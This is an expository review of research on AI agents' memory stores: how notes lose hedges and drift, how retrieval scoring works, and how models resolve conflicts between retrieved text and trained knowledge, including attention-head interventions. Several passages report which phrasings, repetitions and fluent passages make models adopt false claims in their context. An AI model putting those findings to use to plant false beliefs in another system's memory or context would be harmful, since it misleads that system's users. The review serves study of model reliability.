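The loss seems to occur across models. Kwon tried four models as the note-writer behind Mem0, and each removed the uncertainty from at least four of the five remarks. An instruction to preserve hedges and attributions cut wrong grants on hearsay from 45% to 10%, so the loss isn't inevitable. In the main experiment, one model wrote the notes and five different models took turns as the agent, so an agent may act on a memory sentence written by a model with different weights.

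Errors can accumulate when a program repeatedly consolidates its notes. Liu and Zhao tracked how often notes changed an event's status (planned, uncertain or completed). With a Gemma model, the rate rose from 15.8% when the notes were first extracted to 78.1% by the fourth round, and with a Qwen model it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Other conditions varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. In a more controlled comparison, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy for agents using raw records of past attempts, against 43.2% for agents using lessons that a model kept rewriting in place.

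There is a theoretical reason to expect such drift to have a direction. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a result about chains of learners in which each learns only from the previous one's output. If they all update by Bayes' rule from the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence), the chain eventually reproduces that prior, whatever message it started with. Language models are not perfect Bayesian learners, and a working memory store keeps receiving new evidence. Still, a note that a model rewrites many times without fresh evidence may well move towards what the model's prior makes most likely, which for the museum note would be 53rd Street.

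### Old values and new ones

Suppose the user later tells the agent that the museum is on 53rd Street after all. The program could replace the old note, add a second one, or do nothing, and in many systems a model makes the choice. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on which model it is. A Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking, while the 8-billion-weight version kept the fact.

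When a memory needs updating, the most common mistake seems to be leaving it unchanged. On the shorter of the two datasets in *HaluMem*, Mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and missed 74%. No system made a wrong update in more than about 1% of cases. An outdated sentence in memory may therefore show only that the program failed to revise it.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measured this behaviour with the MemProbe test, which borrows its designs from experiments on human memory. Each of its 56 episodes establishes a value and then introduces either a legitimate update or a weak challenge, such as a rumour. The system then answers questions about the current value, the previous value and where the information came from. Plasticity is its accuracy in episodes where it should accept the change,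 and stability is its accuracy in episodes where it should keep the old value.

Of six memory systems, A-MEM had the best balance, with 91.1% plasticity and 85.7% stability. Mem0 did worst on both, at 28.6% and 54.5%. Graphiti and LangMem had similar overall scores (62.5% and 65.2%) but made different mistakes. Graphiti gave the previous value correctly 96.4% of the time, against 67.9% for LangMem, but LangMem was better on the current value (80.4% against 66.1%). If the museum's address had changed, Graphiti would be more likely to get the old address right, and LangMem the new one.

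All six systems had trouble with sources. The answering model got 66.1% of questions about source and conflict status right when it could read the whole episode, but only 41.9% with Graphiti's memory and 17.7% with Mem0's. Ding and Wu examined each of these errors by hand. For each system, they found six to nine errors in which the answering model overlooked a source that was present. The number of errors in which the retrieved memory no longer contained the source varied much more, from one for Cognee to twenty for Mem0, so this loss happens mostly in storage.

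An update can also work as designed and still erase a true belief. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, reports that one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the record of the cold replaced the record of the allergy.

### Which sentences reach the context

Once a store outgrows the context, the program needs a rule for choosing what to retrieve. In Smallville, it gives each sentence a score with three components:

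- Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the sentence.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the program stores the sentence. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
- Relevance compares the sentence with the current situation. The language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

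The program rescales each component so that the lowest value among the stored sentences becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them with equal weights:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program puts the highest-scoring sentences into the context until the space runs out. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

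Suppose the museum agent has three stored sentences and room for two. The user asks for a taxi to the museum. The numbers below are invented, and the rescaled value follows each arrow.

| Memory sentence | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Museum of Modern Art is on 51st Street. | 400 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.00 |
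| The user has a broken ankle and cannot walk far. | 10 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.95 |
| The user likes to pay for taxis by card. | 2 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 1.50 |

The museum sentence is the most relevant of the three, but it is not retrieved because it is old and the model rated it unimportant. The agent will retrieve the sentences about the ankle and the card but will have to get the address from its weights.

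A different importance rating could have changed this result. If the model had rated the address a 5, the card sentence would have been the least important of the three. The museum sentence would then score 1.40 and the card sentence 1.33, so the program would retrieve the address. Importance ratings and embeddings both come from models, so recency is the only part of the score that doesn't depend on training. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so a sentence that the program rarely retrieves tends to become harder to retrieve.

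Park and colleagues saw failures of this kind in Smallville. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but not his memory of hearing about the party. As a result, he wasn't sure whether there was a party, even though he knew what he planned to discuss there.

Searching by similarity alone can miss old records as newer ones accumulate. In Spencer's tests, one system that searched this way answered 88.9% of questions about early events correctly after three weeks of history and 70.4% after nine. The old records were still in the store, but similar newer ones ranked above them.

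### Failing to find a note and failing to use it

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the program may have failed to retrieve the right note, or the model may have had the note and failed to use it. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tried to measure how often each happens. They paired each of three ways of writing memories (raw chunks of conversation, extracted facts and session summaries) with each of three ways of retrieving them (comparing embeddings, matching keywords, and combining the two and having a model rerank the results). They then asked 1,540 questions about ten long conversations.

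Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with reranking. The writing method mattered less than the retrieval method. Yuan and colleagues put its effect at 3 to 8 points, although their results for keyword search differ by 13 points across writing methods. Raw chunks, which need no model to write them, did best with two of the three retrieval methods.

Retrieval failures occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, and utilisation failures on only 4% to 8%. However, Yuan and colleagues also count a question as a retrieval failure when the store never contained enough detail to answer it, so some of these are failures in writing to the store.

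Spencer's results suggest that how a system writes facts to memory can greatly affect its answers. The agent missed 24.2% of questions about facts that an audit found distorted or missing in memory, against 1.6% for facts stored intact. This is only an association, since some facts may be hard both to record and to answer questions about, and the same model judged the notes and the answers.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds that utilisation failures, which occur after the program has retrieved the relevant memory, made up 61% to 62% of all errors in three memory systems. The comparable share in Yuan and colleagues' figures is between about 8% and 33%. The difference probably comes largely from the questions. Yuan and colleagues asked what people had said or done in conversations, which is private information that the weights could not supply. *MemSyco-Bench* includes cases in which a memory conflicts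 with other evidence or the model must work out which of several memories is still valid. The museum note is more like these cases, so we can infer little from Yuan and colleagues' low failure rate about whether the agent would follow the note.

A better way to locate the failure is to repair one step at a time. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) considers an agent that recommends a spring picnic in an open field to a user whose pollen allergy came up in an earlier conversation. The researchers first give the model the right passage from that conversation. If that fixes the recommendation, retrieval was at fault. If it doesn't, they state the preference outright, and if the model still fails, the problem is in applying the information. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, finding a sentence in the context doesn't establish that the agent used it.

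### What this means for the agent's beliefs

In the example with three sentences, the note about 51st Street has no effect on the taxi order, so for that decision it lacks the causal powers that Fodor requires of a belief. The comparison with Inga's unrecalled memory still helps a defender of the memory store if the program usually finds the note when the address matters, but much less if the search keeps missing it, because the note then never guides what the agent does.

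In intermediate cases, the same note might score well when the user asks where the museum is but badly when the user orders a taxi, so the agent would say 51st Street but send the taxi to 53rd. Whether a stored sentence can function as a belief therefore depends on its content, the search rule, and the other sentences competing with it.

A model's training may have strongly influenced the content of a sentence the program retrieves, but this doesn't show that the belief is in the weights. Otto used his brain to write his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers still count the notebook entry as part of his belief. The sentence about 51st Street would also remain in the file if a developer replaced the model.

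But it does make the two stores less independent than they first appeared. A note may agree with the model's closed-book answer because the same weights influenced what the model wrote in the note. This can affect even private facts. The weights contained nothing about Sharon Brown, but what the model had learned about people like her may have helped turn her hope of founding an academy into a stored statement that she was building one.

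## When models follow retrieved text and when they override it

Suppose the search works, and the program puts the sentence about 51st Street into the context when the user asks for the museum's address. The model now has one address in its context and another in its weights. Most of the evidence about which address a model will use comes from question-answering experiments, in which a model reads a short text and answers one question. Early results seemed to contradict each other, and researchers have since explained much of the reason.

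### How the experiments work

In the standard design, the researcher records the model's closed-book answer, supplies a text that supports a different answer, and then records the open-book answer. The model may follow the text, override it, give a third answer, or decline to choose.

The comparison means little unless the model already had a firm answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for an answer and supporting background, then gave the background back to the model as evidence. A model with a firm answer should repeat it. On one set of questions, ChatGPT changed its answer 4.7% of the time and Vicuna-33B, an open model, 16.6%. The researchers discarded the questions where the answer changed. They kept those that a model answered consistently but wrongly, since wrong answers can also be stored in the weights.

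They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer and used another language model to check that the passage supported that answer. One passage gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website.

### The memorisation ratio

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took questions that came with a passage containing the answer and used software to replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked who the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

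They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Let p_o be the share of these for which the model still gives the original answer after the change, and p_s the share for which it gives the substituted answer. The memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the original answer 20 times, the substituted answer 50 times, and another answer 30 times. Then M_R = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) ≈ 0.29. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, so a model with 2 original answers, 5 substituted ones and 93 others would get the same score. Other answers were common in practice. For example, when a passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "The Crazy Chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

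The main model was a version of T5, an older Google language model, trained by the researchers on a large set of questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from that set and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there, so it overrode passages mainly when it had been trained on the answer. On questions similar to the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

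Training also affected how much the model relied on the passage. Models trained with less relevant passages overrode the passage more often, presumably because those passages had often been no help. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A single ratio for a whole set of questions can't show which notes have the most influence, or which facts are easiest to displace. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a score for each, using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The persuasion score measures how much a particular context c changes the answer to a question q about an entity e:

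ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) · log [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ]

Here p(a | c, q(e)) is the probability of the answer a when the context c comes before the question, and p(a | q(e)) is the probability of a averaged over the contexts that might come before the question. The sum covers every possible answer. The score is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

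Suppose the museum model gives 53rd Street an average probability of 0.9 and 51st Street 0.1 across many contexts. With the mistaken note in the context, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The note's persuasion score is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score of the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

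χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q(e))

A question has a high score if the answer depends heavily on whatever text comes first.

Both scores measure how much the model's answer changes, not whether it agrees with the context. A note that moved the model from "53rd Street" to "I don't know" could score as high as one that moved it to "51st Street". A check on one model compared contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The first group had significantly higher persuasion scores for only 59% of the topics with open questions and 34% of those with yes–no questions.

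Du and colleagues computed the scores for six models from the Pythia family, which have up to 12 billion weights, on 122 topics. Contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for yes–no questions but not for open ones. In the model they examined most closely, answers to open questions were significantly less susceptible to context for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics. The most familiar entities nearly always had low susceptibility scores, while scores for unfamiliar ones varied widely.

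### Why fluent passages changed the result

Longpre's software replaces the answer in a passage but leaves other clues to the original. When Xie and colleagues tried the same kind of substitution on a sentence about Washington, D.C., the result described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., but the monument is a clue to that answer. A model that gives the original answer may be using the rest of the passage as well as its weights, so some apparent overriding may come from reading the passage closely.

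The same models mostly followed the text when it was a fluent passage that ChatGPT had written from scratch. On PopQA, a set of questions about topics such as people, films and places, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2 when the context held two such passages and none supporting the model's own answer. The researchers checked 50 cases in which a model overrode a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model's answer.

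This comparison is good evidence that passage quality explains much of the disagreement with Longpre, because only the passages changed and the models stayed the same. Training probably explains some of the rest. Longpre's models had been trained on many of the test questions, while Xie's were general chat models instructed to answer from the evidence.

### Confidence and plausibility

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the retrieved text was from the truth, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg; the reference answer was 30 mg. It followed documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

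Across the subjects, models followed a text less often the further its answer was from their own. They also followed it less often when they were more confident, which the researchers measured by the average probability of the words in the closed-book answer. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, models followed the text 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

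The six models differed a lot. When the document was wrong and the closed-book answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the closed-book answer was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling when to follow the document, not just less inclined to follow it.

GPT-4o might have done better by using information it already had. The researchers compared its confidence in its answers with and without the document, after adjusting for the fact that models are usually more confident when given a document. Keeping the answer with the higher score raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

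By this standard, the museum note should be quite persuasive, because an address two streets away is a small and plausible error, more like 45 mg than 300 mg. But the museum is famous, and the model gives 53rd Street however the question is worded, so it is presumably confident in that answer.

### The three-regime framework

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that many of the older results disagree because they come from three different situations, or regimes:

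- **Single-source updating.** The context contains one text, and nothing else brings the model's own knowledge into play. The quality of the text matters most.
- **Competitive integration.** The context contains the conflicting text and also the model's own answer, or evidence for it. What matters most is how firmly training established the fact.
- **Task-appropriate selection.** The instructions settle which source the model should use.

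Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each conflicting text was a single confident sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a little-known film by Gus Trikonis. In the first condition, the sentence came directly before the question. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, supplied the sentence and asked again. Jeripity Venkata also ran a test with 100 questions, telling the model to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors.

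The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Instructions had the largest effect. On the same 100 questions, all five models followed the sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. Gemini nearly always followed the sentence even after giving its own answer, but it could use its own knowledge when told to, so a high rate of following doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't override the text.

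The fall in the middle column is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message only mentioned what the model had said before. The rate fell to 84.0% when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn and the user then announced a disagreement. Both changes were made together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier turn from the effect of the announcement. DeepSeek's low figure is partly due to the 25.5% of cases in which it gave neither answer.

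A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, affected how often models followed the sentence much more when they had already answered. In that condition, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 71.0% for the most popular third. For Llama, the rates were 84.6% and 53.8%. When given the sentence alone, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time even for the most popular subjects.

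The framework seems useful for deciding which results can be compared, but some of its parts have stronger evidence than others. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the text, so the claim about single texts relies on the earlier studies. The wrong answers were also random, and a few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A plausible text may be harder to ignore. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible conflicting text.

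### The wording of the question and the note

Small changes in wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. *Memory vs. Context?*, a study from September 2026, tested 31 open-weight models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital in this format, but it did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended instead with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country. Perhaps "of course" suggests that something widely known will follow. All the models, including those trained for chat, received plain text to continue, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

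The study also supports Xie's finding about fluent passages. In all 31 models, replacing the single conflicting sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the share of answers that matched the text, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Repeating the false sentence also made models more likely to follow it. With two copies, every Pythia model favoured the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases.

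Unrelated text had no consistent effect. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate for one Ministral model by 38.8 points. An agent's context usually has a lot of unrelated text between a note and the current request, and these results give no general rule for predicting its effect.

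The phrasing of the claim itself also affects whether a model follows it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and compared 16 models with up to about 30 billion weights. They measured the context-following rate, which is one minus the memorisation ratio. A model counted as following the context only if it accepted the false claim and, in a separate yes–no question, rejected the true one.

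Averaged across the models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually persuasive, as were formal language, appeals to authority or emotion, and sentences written as if for a child. Weak claims with words like "might" were unusually unpersuasive, as were questions and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London".

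This makes the loss of attribution that Kwon found in memory systems more worrying. If the user had said "My brother thinks the museum is on 51st Street" and the program stored "The museum is on 51st Street", it would have removed a phrase that tends to make models less likely to follow the statement. But the hearsay phrase "I've heard that" did not differ significantly from the average, which fits Kwon's finding that "reportedly" made little difference to most models.

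### Size and training

Bigger models tend to override retrieved text more often, as Longpre found in 2021. Among the 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, the rank correlation between size and giving the memorised answer was 0.53. This is partly because small models have memorised less. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting text, so they had no memorised answer to give.

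A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will follow retrieved text. In the 2026 study of phrasing, larger Llama and Gemma models followed the text less often, but the chat versions of Qwen3 followed it often at every size. The largest commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed a single sentence almost every time.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, has no consistent effect either. In *Memory vs. Context?*, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points for Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 for the Instruct version of Ministral-3. The phrasing study found that it usually made models follow retrieved text less, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. A developer who switches an agent to a new model therefore can't assume that the new model will treat the agent's notes as the old one did.

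### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) found that models were less likely to adopt an update to a fact that changes often, as measured by the number of edits to it on Wikipedia and Wikidata. One might expect the reverse, since a model's training data may be out of date on such facts, for example who holds an office. Uncertainty about the answer did not consistently predict whether a model would adopt the update.

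Augenstein (2025), in a lecture on this work titled *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes changeability as the strongest and most consistent negative predictor across models, ahead of popularity. But in *DYNAMICQA*, a statistical model of the persuasion score accounted for only about 14% of the variation.

On PopQA, Jeripity Venkata instead found that popularity predicted overriding and that the number of edits did not improve the prediction. This may be because PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, for which edit counts are a poor indicator of whether the fact has changed. The counts also included edits to everything recorded about a subject, not just the fact in question. So changeability may matter mainly for facts that do change.

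If that is right, it's a problem for agents with memory stores. A note that records a new office-holder or a company's new headquarters is useful because the weights are out of date, and models may be most likely to override notes like these.

### More than one text

An agent may retrieve several notes at once. When Xie and colleagues put passages supporting both the closed-book answer and a conflicting one in the context, the models became much more likely to keep their closed-book answers. With one passage on each side, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. With one passage for the closed-book answer and two against, the ratios were 30.0% and 50.3%. The models generally followed the majority of passages, but GPT-4 favoured its closed-book answer about half the time even when most passages contradicted it.

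The order of the passages affected some models' answers. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came second, whereas GPT-4's barely changed. If the museum agent's store contained both addresses, its answer could depend on which one the program listed first.

Models sometimes still answer from their weights when given many false passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models gave memorised answers in 2% to 15% of cases even when the researchers had altered every passage. In *ClashEval*, adding four similar documents reduced the rate at which GPT-4o followed a wrong document from 58.2% to 38.3%.

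Irrelevant text can also keep a model from using what it knows. When Xie and colleagues supplied only an irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its closed-book answer in 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%. Llama2-7B gave an answer based on the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. Choosing "uncertain" is reasonable if the task is to answer from the evidence, but it means that an agent with the wrong notes in its context won't necessarily answer from its weights.

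### Documents from the real world

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the conflict deliberately. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) instead used claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, with evidence gathered by automated web search. People labelled the 5,490 examples in its main dataset for whether the evidence was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

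According to Augenstein, retrieved evidence rarely conflicted with the model's knowledge, and artificial datasets exaggerate how often models depart from what a text supports. Models relied more on texts that closely resembled the claim and on pages from fact-checking sites, and less on long texts. No single feature predicted when a model would fail to use its evidence.

It's unclear whether confident language makes models more likely to follow real documents. Augenstein suggests that it partly explains why fact-checking pages had so much influence, but Jeripity Venkata reads the same study as finding almost no correlation between a document's assertiveness and models' use of it.

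Conflicts also arise when nobody has planted a false text. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compared the answers models gave from their own knowledge with those they reached using external tools, mostly on exam-style and mathematical questions. GPT-4o's two answers differed in 14.1% of cases. The tool-based answer was right in 7.2% of all cases, the model's own answer was right in 2.7%, and both were wrong in the remaining 4.2%. For one small Llama model, the tool-based answer was the right one in only 1.2% of cases and the model's own answer in 38.1%, probably because it used the tools badly. Whether a system should follow the external source therefore depends on the system.

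### From supplied passages to an agent's notes

The museum agent's situation is closest to the condition with a single sentence and no instruction about which source to use. The five models in that experiment followed the sentence between 85% and 99% of the time, so an agent built on one of them would probably answer 51st Street if the program retrieved the note. It could easily answer differently if its instructions told it to check notes against its own knowledge.

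This is still an extrapolation, because the experiments used passages written by someone else. An agent's program may present a note as the agent's own memory or as a record of what the user said, and either label could affect how the model treats it. GPT-5.5 may have been less likely to follow a new source because its own earlier answer was in the conversation. A model might similarly be more likely to follow a note in its own words, but these experiments did not test that.

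The texts were also mostly false, because a false text makes it easy to see which source the model used. A working memory store should contain many more true notes than false ones, so a model that nearly always follows its notes may be doing the right thing. A high rate of following in these experiments shows that texts influence the model strongly, but not how often an agent would go wrong in practice.

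Finally, most of the experiments test only a single answer. Xie's models had to choose between two answers and "uncertain", and the models in the phrasing study had to answer yes or no. None of them had to act on the answer by ordering a taxi, and none could look up the address or ask the user which street was right. The memorisation ratio doesn't measure these options. An agent that has them may answer "51st Street" when asked but check a map before it sends the car.

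## How the network settles a conflict between text and training

The experiments so far recorded only the model's answers. To find out how a model arrives at 51st or 53rd Street, researchers measure and alter the network's internal activity while it answers. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable because models sometimes hallucinate the reasoning they write down, as *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) notes.

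The network might hold two answers, 51st Street from the note and 53rd Street from training, and have a mechanism that selects between them. Or it might have no settled answer until someone asks, and then assemble one from the question and the surrounding text. In the second case, it is harder to say that the weights contain the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street.

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

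The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the list at one position after layer l, aˡ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mˡ is what its feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next word.

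Attention heads move information between positions. When the model is about to complete "The museum is on", a head can bring information from "51st" in the note to the final position. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Researchers often credit these layers with recalling stored facts, such as adding information about Poland where the text mentions Poland. However, Augenstein reports that in one analysis, removing most of the feed-forward neurons barely changed the model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may encode knowledge too.

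Each component adds to a running total, so researchers can convert one component's contribution into scores for the next word and see which answer scores higher. They test whether the component affects the network's answer by scaling its output up or down, setting it to zero, or replacing it with its output from another run.

### A head for memorised capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the earlier one about Poland and London. They then looked for heads that raised or lowered the score of the real capital relative to the false one.

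One of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, in a middle layer, strongly pushed the answer towards the real capital. Yu and colleagues multiplied its signal by −0.7, which reversed its effect. The false capital from the text then rose from 26% to 86% of answers, and the real capital fell from 43% to 4%.

Pushing the model towards its memorised answers was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to about 50%. Amplifying a different head that favoured the text cut real capitals by about 20 percentage points but raised false ones by only 12 points, so some of the new answers must have been neither the real capital nor the false one.

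The head mainly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same changes on a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer memorised and in-context answers and more invalid ones. The head therefore looks more like part of how the model recalls geography than a general switch between answering from the text and answering from training.

### Suppressing the copied word

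In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, favoured the false answer in 96% of cases.

Two heads near the end of the network did the most to counter the false answer. Unexpectedly, they used information from the position of "Google" to lower that word's score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the true answer won, it was presumably because other parts of the network had already given it the second-highest score.

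Ortu and colleagues made these two heads give five times as much attention to the false word. The true answer then won in 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced these main results but found that they depend on the prompts. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers. Nearly all of those asked which company makes a product, and the product's name usually included the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model could find the true answer in the question. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, the two-head change made the true answer dominant in only three categories, all related to vehicles or technology.

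Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as the intervention. When the second sentence was rewritten as a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer about 50% of the time, up from 5% in the original format, with no internal change. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads are involved in that model, or the method failed to find the important ones.

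### Memory heads and context heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traces the order of events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking components and connections at different depths. Feed-forward layers mattered mostly early on, when they added information to the representations of words such as the country's name. Attention heads then carried first the relation ("capital of") and then the country to the final position. In the later layers, some heads, which the paper calls context heads, brought over the false capital from the text, while others, called memory heads, extracted the real capital from the representation of the country's name. The paper locates the conflict at the point where the contributions of these two kinds of head meet.

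In one variation, the context contained one sentence giving the real capital and another giving a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the real capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the text and no longer extracted it from the country's name. Similarly, an agent with both museum addresses in its notes might answer "53rd Street" by copying a note, even though its weights could have supplied the same address.

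Jin and colleagues then silenced selected heads in eight models with up to 13 billion weights. Depending on which heads they silenced, average use of the memorised capital rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, or average use of the capital in the text rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. They had chosen the heads using capitals, but silencing them also affected answers on other topics, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, for example, use of memorised answers about continents rose from 41.5% to 53.1%.

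These large effects seem to support the view that the network produces two answers and selects between them, with one group of attention heads for the text and another for training. But nearly all the conflicts consisted of a single false sentence.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether attention heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes. Their ParaConflict dataset presents the same false claim either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage that elaborates on it.

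The researchers removed attention heads from Gemma-2b one at a time. When a single sentence contradicted the model's training, removing any one of the four most influential heads raised the probability of the false answer given in the text by between 0.11 and 0.18, so all four had been lowering it. When a whole passage contradicted the training, removing either of two of these heads still raised that probability a little, but removing either of the other two lowered it, by 0.17 and 0.13. Those two heads were now making the text's answer more likely.

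Interventions also interfered with each other. With a conflicting passage in the context, the unmodified model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24. Intervening on the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although each of the ten changes helped when made alone.

The likely reason is that later heads work on the output of earlier ones, so removing an early head may change what a later one does. Li and colleagues designed a method that avoids much of this problem by running the model twice. The first run records the chosen heads' outputs without intervention, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. With conflicting passages, this raised Gemma's average accuracy on the true answers from 0.2% to 73.4%, while a version that ran the model only once reached 52.7%. For Llama2-7B,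 the two-run method raised accuracy from 0.2% to 83.0%. The models could therefore still produce the memorised answer in a setting where they almost never did so without intervention.

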